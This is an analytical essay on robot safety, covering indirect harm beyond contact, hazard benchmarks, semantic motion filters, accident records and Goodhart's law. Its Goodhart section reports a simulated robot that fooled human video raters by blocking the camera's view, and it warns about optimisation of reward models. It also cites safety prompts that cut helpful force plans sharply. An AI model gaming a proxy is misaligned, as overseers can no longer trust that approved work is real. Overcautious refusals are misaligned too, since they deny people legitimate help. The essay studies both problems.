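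When two "people" headed for the hole, the robot often hesitated between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. The researchers had also told it what counted as a danger, and its simulated people moved in straight lines unless something got in their way. The simulator could not predict that a person might believe a false message or that a machine might start when the robot left a light beam.

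### What ASIMOV-2.0 tests

AI models trained on text, images and video have much broader knowledge of everyday dangers. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could apply this knowledge. Their Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 hospital emergency departments.

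The researchers took reports from 2023 and rebalanced them so that common injuries would not crowd out rare ones. One AI model turned each report into a short scene and proposed an action for a robot, and a second model could criticise the result and send it back for revision. In one scene, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. Five people then answered questions about each scene, and the researchers discarded scenes on which the answers differed too much, leaving 319 written scenes. A video generator produced another 287 scenes as clips of five to ten seconds.

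Jindal and colleagues note that over half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home, where the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Most of these dangers have little to do with a robot's strength.

On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the most likely injury from four options in 92.3 per cent of the written scenes. They were worse at predicting the effects of an action, which matters more than identifying the danger when a robot is choosing what to do. The best scores were 74 per cent for judging whether an action would remove, reduce, increase or not affect the risk, and 66 per cent for judging how severe an injury could still be after the action.

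Most models were even less accurate at recognising risks in video than in written scenes. Accuracy fell by 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5, but only modestly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's models may have had an advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the scenes and another Google model generated the videos, although people supplied the correct answers.

The models also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56 per cent of clips. A crate takes about 0.8 seconds to fall three metres, so placing that moment 0.75 seconds too late would use up nearly all the time available. The models were also judging recorded clips, so a correct answer does not show that a model would have raised the alarm while the events were still unfolding.

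Another part of the benchmark applies directly to dropped loads. Jindal and colleagues gave models a picture and a statement of a robot's limits, such as that it cannot lift more than 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects it could handle safely. Across 164 such tasks, the models' answers broke the stated limits between 38.6 and 75 per cent of the time. In one example, a robot with a simple clamp had to avoid any grip that would let an unbalanced object rotate out, and all three leading models pointed to an unsafe place.

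Every model did better with more computation before answering, and further training on worked examples of safety reasoning produced models that scored higher than all the others. But the extra computation takes time, which a robot may not have when something is falling. The smaller, faster models that could run inside a robot generally scored lower.

These figures are from September 2025. The developers have since released stronger models, so the figures probably understate what current systems can recognise. They are weaker evidence of what a robot will do. In the SafeStage tests of 2026, giving control models information about the hazard did not make them complete more tasks safely. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes a related failure, in which a robot interprets the task correctly and produces a plausible plan, but then takes actions that contradict the plan.

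Emergency records will contain few cases of somebody dying because a machine blocked an exit or delayed an ambulance. A benchmark built on past injuries can therefore test knowledge of poisoning and falls much more thoroughly than knowledge of dangers that robots might introduce.

### Turning a judgement into a motion constraint

A model's hazard prediction can prevent harm only if it changes how the robot moves. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that uses such predictions to adjust the robot's motion. Their standard example is an arm carrying a cup of water across a table with a laptop on it. An ordinary collision checker would allow the cup to pass over the laptop, because the two never touch.

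The system first uses camera images to build a three-dimensional map in which each object has a label. For every object, it queries a language model about which positions of the cup would be unsafe, whether the arm should move cautiously nearby and whether it must keep the cup upright. For the laptop, the outputs are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

The software then turns "above" into a region of space by stretching the laptop's outline upwards beyond the arm's reach and fitting a smooth shape around it. A function h of the gripper's position is positive outside this region, zero on its boundary and negative inside. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

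rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The closer the gripper gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach, and at the boundary it may not go any further.

For example, if h is the distance to the region in metres and α(h) is h per second, the gripper may approach at up to 20 cm per second from 20 cm away, but only 5 cm per second from 5 cm away. A "caution" label could halve both limits. If a command from an operator or a learned policy would exceed the limit, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command.

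The mathematics guarantees that a gripper which starts outside the region stays outside if the map is right and the arm follows its commands, but not that the language model identified the right dangers. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that such models still make mistakes when they translate rules into limits on force and position, and that data on failures and near misses are scarce.

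*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) replaces the forbidden region with a risk that varies from place to place. For each pair of objects, such as a cup and a laptop, a model gives six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction, and a distance σ over which the risk fades. Carrying a heavy tool above a glass can therefore count as more dangerous than carrying it beside the glass.

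They also account for things in the way. If a shelf separates the cup from the laptop, a spill is less likely to reach it. The method compares the straight-line distance s with the length g of the shortest path through open space, and sets the risk to

V = φ(w × s / g) × exp(−g² / 2σ²)

where w is the weight for that direction and φ is a function that rises gently at first and very steeply near 1. Suppose the cup is 10 cm above the laptop, w is 0.8 and σ is 15 cm. With nothing in between, s and g are equal and V is about 32 in the settings that Lee and colleagues use. If a shelf lengthens the open path to 40 cm, V drops to about 0.29, less than a hundredth as much.

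The planner adds this risk to a path's other penalties, such as its length. The robot will normally go round the laptop, but may pass over it if every other path has a higher total penalty. φ is 40 for a weight of 0.8 and about 134,000 for a weight of 0.99, so designers can make some places almost forbidden. Brunke's filter is safer if the model has correctly identified a deadly position, but the risk field works better if the model has exaggerated a minor danger.

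In three simulated household scenes involving fragile objects, a laptop and a hot stove, paths planned with the risk field were less exposed to semantic risk than paths planned only to avoid collisions. The simulator supplied the objects' positions and people assigned the labels, so the comparison tests the geometry more than the model's judgement.

Either method could keep a robot from carrying a crate over someone's head, if the model identifies this as dangerous. Both do much less to prevent other kinds of indirect harm, because they constrain where the robot carries things, not what it blocks, starts or says. Their treatment of barriers could even cause errors when the robot is in a doorway. Lee and colleagues set the risk between two places to zero if no open path connects them, which is reasonable for spilled water but would be a serious mistake for a person whom the robot has shut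 in a burning room.

### Dependence on context and delay

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* places physical and semantic safety on a spectrum with two axes: how much a judgement about safety depends on context, and how long the effect takes to appear. These axes can help explain why some dangers are harder to foresee than others. The paper doesn't discuss the four indirect routes as a group, but they fit on the axes roughly as follows.

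| Route to injury | Dependence on context | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Contact load, for comparison | Low: mainly the body part, the surface and whether the person can move away | Under a second |
| Falling or rolling object | Moderate: what it weighs, how far it can travel and who is in its path | Under a second for a dropped crate, a day or more for a badly placed bottle |
| Blocked exit or rescue | High: whether anyone needs to get through | Minutes in an emergency, but the robot may have parked there hours earlier |
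| Another machine | High: what the control does and who is inside the machine | Often seconds |
| False belief | Very high: what the person already knows, and what she will do | Seconds for the electrician, days or longer for others |

A force gauge works when harm is immediate and can be recognized with little context. A semantic filter can handle more context, but it checks only the robot's present position, so it is of little use for predicting that a bottle will fall tomorrow. Winfield's robot predicted future events, but its model covered only a very simple world. To foresee harm from a false belief, a robot would need to predict a person's reasoning, possibly over several days.

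The two axes don't measure everything that makes prediction difficult. Whether a button starts a baler depends heavily on context, yet a single label or interlock can make the danger obvious. A robot has no such label to show that the electrician has misunderstood it. Sinha and colleagues' paper leaves open whether one set of methods can cover the whole spectrum.

### Undecidability and the cautious checker

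Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* that no amount of progress could produce a perfect predictor of harm. They construct an artificial but fully deterministic version of the trolley problem in which a robot has two choices. One is clearly better, but which one depends on whether a certain computer program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program.

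*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same result to harm in general. If a checker could correctly determine, for any program, whether running it would harm people, it could also solve Turing's problem. For any harmless calculation, one can write a program that runs the calculation and then, if it finishes, injures someone. That program is harmful exactly when the calculation finishes. Since Turing's problem cannot be solved, no such checker exists.

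This proves that no checker can be right about every possible program, but a particular robot may still be predictable, and engineers routinely verify particular programs. Real robots also have finite memory, so in theory one could examine all their possible states, though there are far too many for this to be practical. An accurate one-minute simulation can show whether a robot will injure someone in the next minute.

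A checker can also avoid the problem by approving an action only when it can prove that the action is safe. It rejects everything else, including many harmless actions. Turing's result doesn't rule this out, and the SARA shield already works this way for contact.

This is a good reply to the undecidability argument, but it assumes that refusing is safe. If a robot is already in a doorway when its checker runs out of approved actions, it may have no safe option, because stopping there can also do harm.

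A designer could extend the shield's method by requiring the robot to have a verified route to a harmless parking place before each move, just as it must now have a verified way to brake. The robot would then never enter a doorway that it might be unable to leave. This guarantee would no longer hold if the power failed or a crowd blocked the route. It would also depend on someone correctly deciding which parking places are harmless, and a harmless place could become harmful later, for example if a fire hose were installed behind it.

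### The poisoning in "The Naked Sun"

Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) describes a kind of indirect harm that better computation would not prevent. The First Law forbids Asimov's robots to injure a human being, but the detective Elijah Baley works out how a murderer can use them to poison someone. One robot puts the poison into a drink without knowing that anybody will drink it, and another serves the drink without knowing what is in it. Baley concludes that the law forbids only harm that a robot knows it is doing.

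Even if each robot predicted the consequences of its action as well as its information allowed, the victim would still be poisoned. A cautious checker might stop the first robot by forbidding it to add any unidentified liquid to a drink. The second robot has no such warning, so to be equally cautious it would have to refuse to serve anything whose history it couldn't trace, which would make it useless as a waiter.

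A shared record of what each robot had handled would help more, because the second robot could use it to discover that the glass contained poison. An STPA analyst who drew both robots on one diagram could also find the danger and require such a record. But the record would cover only the robots connected to it, so it would miss a step that a murderer did by hand.

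## The argument over force limits as a proxy for harmlessness

A force limit would not have prevented the poisoning in *The Naked Sun*. Still, people who work beside force-limited robots often call them safe, and some of their reasons are good. Somebody who trusts a force limit may be making any of four claims:

- sufficiency: a robot that stays under the limit cannot injure anyone;
- necessity: a robot that can exceed the limit is not harmless;
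- indication: robots with lower limits injure fewer people;
- contribution: the limit deals with contact and other measures deal with the rest, so it belongs in a safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for its use.

Few engineers would defend the explicit claim that a force limit is enough to make a robot harmless. People tend to assume it when they shorten "this arm can't hurt you by pushing" to "this arm can't hurt you".

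### Whether staying under the limit is enough

Written out in full, the argument for sufficiency has three premises:

1. A person is injured only if some physical cause acts on her body.
2. The robot's contact load never gets high enough to injure her.
3. The robot's action can bring a physical cause to bear on her body only through its contact load.

If all three are true, the robot cannot injure her, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

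The claim that injury needs a physical cause is true if "cause" includes things like smoke, cold and lack of oxygen, but false if it means only a blow or a squeeze. The argument is persuasive partly because readers accept the premise in its broad sense, then think only of blows when they read about the contact load.

A force limit in the robot's settings is not enough to show that contact will stay harmless. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet for people who build and inspect these installations, requires the layout to keep the head and neck out of the arm's reach as far as possible, and prohibits any contact with the eyes or larynx. Even a soft push must not knock the operator over. Large, angular or heavy workpieces are unsuitable because their inertia normally makes the contact exceed the limits. A knife in the gripper is also a problem. Worn joints, worn brakes,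 a crash or a new program can all change the forces, so DGUV wants inspectors to check them again, normally every year.

An engineer can address each of these points and make the second premise very nearly true. But improving the force limit does not make the third premise, the contact-only assumption, any truer. A crate dropped from an open gripper is a counterexample, because it can injure someone the robot never touches.

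A defender can weaken the premise to say that a robot's action *rarely* injures anyone except through contact. The conclusion then becomes that a robot under the limit rarely injures anyone. This is a claim about frequency that logic can't settle, and it may well be true in some places and false in others.

### The case for the limit

The best argument for force limits is that they keep working when other things go wrong. A Class I arm cannot exceed 50 N even if its camera is dirty, its software has a bug and the worker beside it has ignored her training. Every method for foreseeing indirect harm relies on at least one of the camera, the software and the worker.

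For stronger robots, the limit depends on a control system, but that system must meet a demanding standard. DGUV asks for performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in 114 years of continuous running. By comparison, leading AI models in the ASIMOV-2.0 tests of 2025 misidentified the most likely injury in about 8 per cent of written scenes. The gap is very wide, even though failures per hour and errors per question are different measures and newer models are probably better.

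On most force-limited robots the limit is a setting, which weakens the case for using it as a proxy for harmlessness. DGUV notes that someone has to change it when the robot first goes into service or gets a new task. Entering the wrong number can make the limit useless even if no part fails.

Defenders can also say that a weak robot has fewer ways to do harm of any kind. It can't hold an adult down, break through a machine's fence or push a pallet of bricks off a ledge. The limit prevents these things even though it wasn't designed to. Low force is therefore a sign of lower overall risk, though not a guarantee against harm by other routes. The limit helps considerably with harm from heavy objects, but hardly at all with harm done through buttons, network commands or false statements.

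The third argument is that an employer can choose the robot's surroundings. In a factory cell, a safety engineer can bolt the arm to a bench, give it light plastic parts to handle, keep it away from exits and other machines' controls, and give it no speech output. Contact is then almost the only way the arm can hurt somebody.

A force limit prevents more injuries where more of the danger comes from contact. In the Korean accident figures, 88 per cent of the operators' injuries came from crushing or collision. A limit that prevented nine in ten of these would reduce total injuries by 79 per cent. Where contact causes a fifth of injuries, the same limit would reduce the total by 18 per cent. The defenders' case is therefore strong for factories like those in the Korean figures, while the critics' case depends on how much other places differ from those factories.

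### What accident records show

The most thorough count of deaths is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years.

In 32 of the 41 deaths (78 per cent), the description mentions direct contact with a robot that was moving under its own power. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and 24 descriptions mention maintenance. Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, although annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017.

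The other nine deaths could include indirect harm, because Layne's definition would also have covered someone who fell from a height while servicing a robot. But some descriptions were too short to mention contact, so he regards the shares he took from the descriptions as lower bounds. At most nine of the 41 deaths were indirect, and possibly none were.

Nonfatal injuries look much the same. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) covers 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, drawn from the reports that employers must send to OSHA after the most serious injuries, such as amputations. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. These are the injuries one would expect from being caught, hit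 or run over, so Sanders and colleagues call for guards and for sensors that can detect a single hand or foot.

Both studies support limiting contact, but neither compares force-limited robots with others, so neither tests whether robots with lower limits injure fewer people. Most of the deaths Layne found seem to involve traditional industrial robots, which are strong enough to crush a person to death. Deaths caused by contact with these robots don't show how force-limited ones would kill.

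A much larger set of mostly minor injuries gives a more mixed picture. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in the state's insurance records, 85 per cent of them for injuries that kept the worker off the job for a week or less. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 57.9 per cent of the claims, overexertion for 20.6 per cent, falls, slips and trips for 10.6 per cent, and exposure to harmful substances or environments for 8.6 per cent. Falls, slips and trips made up 29.5 per cent of the total cost, averaging $21,498 a claim compared with $7,718 for all claims.

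The 42 per cent of claims without contact include injuries the robot did not cause, so the figure is not the share of indirect harm. Someone who strains her back loading parts into a robot's workstation has made a "robot-related" claim, although the robot did nothing to her. The robot had no power in at least 202 of the 1,076 claims. The 207 claims for falls and harmful exposures are better candidates for indirect harm, but the published categories don't show how many of them the robot caused.

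The figures also do not show that force-limited robots are dangerous. Suresh and colleagues class 75.7 per cent of the claims as collaborative, by which they mean applications such as assembly, handling and welding in which a person worked with the robot. The data begin in 2001, years before force-limited arms became common.

Claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues think that new safety standards, including those for collaborative applications, may have helped. This decline is the closest thing to evidence in these records that such rules work. But the study has no count of the robots in use and no comparison group, and much else about Ohio's factories changed in the same period.

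### What the records are likely to miss

Suppose a robot leaves a box half over the edge of a shelf, and it falls on a worker the next day. The accident report will probably record that a falling box struck her. If nobody knows that a robot put the box there, a search for "robot" won't find the report. If a robot signals a press to start and the press kills someone, the investigator may list the press as the source of the injury and not mention the signal.

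Contact injuries are easier to recognise because the robot is still there, often with the victim caught in it. The records should therefore undercount indirect harm more than direct harm. All three sets of records cover only people at work, so they leave out customers, patients and passers-by.

Even the count of deaths is uncertain. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports an earlier NIOSH figure of at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a period two years longer. Layne notes that there is no unambiguous definition of a robot, and he believes his search probably missed some deaths.

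The share of deaths that were indirect depends heavily on the size of the undercount. If all nine deaths without recorded contact were indirect, and two more went unrecognised for each of them, 27 of 59 deaths would have been indirect, or 46 per cent. If the nine were poorly described contact deaths and no indirect deaths were missed, the share would be zero. The records are compatible with either figure. It seems unlikely that bolted-down factory robots caused many deaths that nobody noticed, but that judgement applies only to factories. Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed accident narratives, which would help if investigators also had to record what set the injuring object or machine in motion.

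### Open settings and more capable planners

Critics of force limits mostly accept that the limits work in a factory cell. They object to extending that conclusion to homes, hospitals and streets, where the employer doesn't choose the surroundings. A robot there may pass stairs, stoves, wheelchairs and fire doors in a single errand, and the assumption that it can harm people only through contact no longer holds.

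A second objection is that force limits do not account for the robot's abilities. An arm that repeats one programmed movement does only what its programmer thought of, but a planner that searches for its own way to complete a task will consider methods that nobody has checked. If the only safety rule limits contact force, the planner will treat every method without contact as equally safe.

A force limit leaves more risk if the harmful plans it allows are also the ones a planner tends to pick. Suppose one in every hundred plans that satisfy the limit is dangerous for some other reason. If danger is unrelated to speed, a planner that picks the fastest plan will pick a dangerous one 1 per cent of the time, however many plans it examines. But if the dangerous plans are always the fastest, because dropping a part is quicker than handing it over and waiting in a corridor is quicker than keeping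 it clear, the planner will pick a dangerous plan whenever it examines at least one. This will happen 1 − 0.99⁵ or about 5 per cent of the time if it examines five plans, and 99 per cent of the time if it examines 500.

Real tasks presumably fall in between. Being careful usually takes longer, so there is reason to expect at least a weak link between danger and speed.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits only the states where M is at least some threshold c. A force limit fits this model, with M as the safety margin,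 c as zero, and G as how safe people actually are.

**Regressional** Goodhart occurs because a proxy is never perfect. If the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise, choosing a high M also selects for noise that happens to be high. Suppose a hospital scores robots by how gently they touch a test dummy and buys the one with the highest score. If the scores and true safety are on the same scale, and noise varies as much as true safety does, a robot that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points safer. It is still a better choice than a low-scoring robot. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable, but it only makes the proxy less useful, not harmful.

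**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy leads to unusual conditions in which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A robot that hands a worker a 5 kg part has to press it lightly into her hands, which lowers the margin. If its designer rewards it for maximising the margin, it may learn to drop the part into a tray beside her instead, which keeps the margin at 1. A higher margin meant gentler handling only up to the point where the robot had to let go of the part to raise it further. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of artificial agents, notes that such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes so sharply.

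Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy without changing what made it a good guide. Contact force and indirect harm may be correlated because both depend on the size of the job. Strong robots push hard, and they also carry heavy loads and work beside powerful machines. Replacing a large robot with a small one reduces both force and indirect harm, but covering the large robot in touch-sensitive padding reduces only the force, because the robot still lifts 200 kg over people's heads.

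Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. A supplier might build a robot that barely meets the Class I limits and sell it for use with a heavy gripper, which the classification doesn't count. The planner that looks for the fastest permitted plan is a similar case, even if harming people is not one of its goals and it doesn't represent the force limit as an obstacle.

Defenders can fairly reply to some of these arguments that a force limit is a ceiling, so the robot doesn't have to push as gently as possible. Once the margin is above zero, the robot isn't rewarded for increasing it, so the handover example arises only if a designer turns the limit into a score. This weakens the regressional and extremal arguments. It doesn't answer the causal problem or help with a planner that optimises speed, because the optimisation pressure in those cases comes from the task.

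*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a condition for when a proxy becomes actively harmful. The proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the amount by which the proxy overstates it. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If ξ has a power-law tail thicker than that of G, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, then among the highest values of M, G tends to be lower when M is higher.

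Indirect harm plausibly has such a tail. Most of the harm a force limit misses is trivial, such as a dropped cup, but occasionally it would miss a fire in an occupied building. Contact injuries by a single arm have no equivalent, because the arm can only crush people within its reach. Nobody seems to have measured the distribution, though, so this is a reason for concern and not a result about robots. The model also assumes that someone selects for high values of M, which a ceiling alone doesn't do.

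There is some evidence that robots exploit proxies. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge video clips. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This shows that a learning system can satisfy a proxy without achieving the goal, even with no intention to deceive. However, the proxy was human approval of a video, and nobody could have been hurt.

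There is less evidence about deliberate manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models optimized to score well on a learned measure of quality. The paper says its results probably do not capture adversarial effects because its models were too weak to use such strategies. It warns that stronger models might behave differently, and models have become much more capable since then.

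No published case seems to show a robot under a force limit shifting towards harm that the limit doesn't measure. The unsafe results in the SafeStage tests came from models placing objects badly, with no force limit to work around. So far, such errors are a better-documented cause of indirect harm than optimisation around a force limit.

### Force that helps

The necessity claim fails even without considering indirect harm, because a strong robot can be harmless if a fence keeps people out of its reach. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American workplaces from 2005 to 2011, when force-limited arms were still rare. An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. Even if strong robots occasionally kill a maintenance worker, they can evidently make work safer by taking over dangerous jobs.

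People sometimes need a robot to press hard on them, which is a problem for the claim even though a defender might restrict it to robots that touch people. When someone's heart stops, a rescuer has to push the breastbone down about 5 cm, repeatedly, to keep blood moving. *Finite Element Analysis of a Rib Cage Model*, a computer simulation, puts the force needed at about 500 N, and at about 550 N for 6 cm, the recommended maximum depth. *Chest compression efficacy of child resuscitators* cites an earlier study that also found a force of about 500 N, for 5.1 cm.

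For comparison, ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot to press on the chest with up to 140 N, or twice that in a brief impact. Adequate chest compressions need more than three and a half times the sustained limit and ten times the Class I limit. With Fmax at 140 N, the safety margin would be about −2.6 at every compression, and a robot that respected the limit could not help the patient.

Chest compressions often break ribs, but by the definition of counterfactual harm they do not harm a patient who survives because of them. She would otherwise be dead, and she is not worse off alive with a broken rib. A defender would therefore be wrong to insist that the compressions did her harm that was worth doing.

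The stronger, practical reply is that a robot allowed to press with 500 N has to detect that the person's heart has stopped. If it mistakes a sleeping man for one in cardiac arrest, it may break his ribs needlessly. The force limit was attractive because it didn't depend on perception, and an exception for resuscitation brings that dependence back. Ambulance crews avoid this problem with mechanical compression devices. A person makes the diagnosis, straps the device to the patient and switches it on, and the device presses to a set depth with whatever force that takes.

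The same problem arises in other emergencies. Dragging an unconscious 70 kg person out of a smoky room takes about 343 N if the coefficient of friction between clothes and floor is 0.5. A robot limited to 50 N could not drag the person out or open an exit door that takes 133 N to start swinging.

Safeguards in software can also block helpful actions. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, tested AI models that plan how hard a robot should push or grip, with and without an added instruction based on Asimov's First Law. For pushing and twisting motions, the instruction reduced the share of harmful requests that produced a forceful plan from 53 to 19 per cent, and the share of helpful ones from 50 to 39 per cent. For gripping, harmful responses fell from 67 to 1.7 per cent and helpful ones from 91 to 45 per cent.

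These safeguards were sentences in a prompt. A physical cap would be even blunter, because it would limit force in a rescue as much as in an assault. However, Xie and colleagues counted a response as helpful if the model supplied enough force for a helpful request, and didn't check whether the motion would have worked. Some of the lost help may therefore have failed anyway.

This is not a reason to remove force limits from ordinary robots. A warehouse arm works near people's hands all day and will almost never be the only thing that could save someone's life. The drawback of a force limit is more serious for a robot that spends the night alone with a frail person.

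### The comparison with less-lethal weapons

Police have long used devices designed to have a limited direct effect on the body, such as electric-shock weapons, tear gas and rubber bullets. Many forces used to call these devices "non-lethal" but now call them "less-lethal", because people kept dying after police used them.

A Taser fires two darts and sends short electrical pulses between them that make the muscles contract. The pulses rarely kill a healthy adult directly, though doctors disagree about how rarely. But a person whose muscles have locked can't break a fall with their hands. In September 2008, a police officer in Brooklyn fired a Taser at Iman Morales, a distressed man standing on a ledge about three metres above the pavement. He fell on his head and died. A 70 kg person who falls that far lands with about 2,060 J of energy, all of it from the fall rather than the Taser. The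 New York police said the order to fire appeared to have broken their guidelines, which advised against using the weapon on people who might fall from a height. That rule concerns where the weapon is used rather than how strong the shock is, just as a no-go zone restricts where a robot can go rather than how much force it can use.

On 1 October 2022, police fired tear gas at football supporters, including some in the stands, at the Kanjuruhan stadium in Malang, Indonesia. People rushed for the exits, some of which were shut or too narrow, and 135 died. A police spokesman cited medical experts as saying that the victims had died from lack of oxygen in the crush, not from the gas. The government's fact-finding team concluded that the gas was the main cause. Both statements can be true, because the victims could have suffocated in a crush that would not have happened without the gas. A weaker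 gas would have helped only if it had been too weak to make people run.

The rate of deaths from Tasers or tear gas does not indicate what rate to expect from robots. Officers use these weapons deliberately to overpower or disperse people, so falls and stampedes are close to the intended effect, whereas most contact between robots and people is accidental or incidental.

It does point to a risk in the contribution claim, which is otherwise the easiest of the four to accept. People use a device more freely when they believe it can't kill. The police at Kanjuruhan would hardly have fired live rounds into a full stand. If a weapon is a hundredth as deadly per shot as a gun but officers fire it 200 times as often, it will kill twice as many people.

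Force limits are also meant to let robots work in places they couldn't before, since an employer can take down the fence. If a limited arm is a tenth as likely to injure someone in each hour spent beside it, but people spend 20 times as many hours there, injuries will double. The fall in Ohio's claims suggests that no such increase happened in its factories up to 2020. Whether one happens in homes will depend partly on whether buyers still keep these robots away from the stairs.
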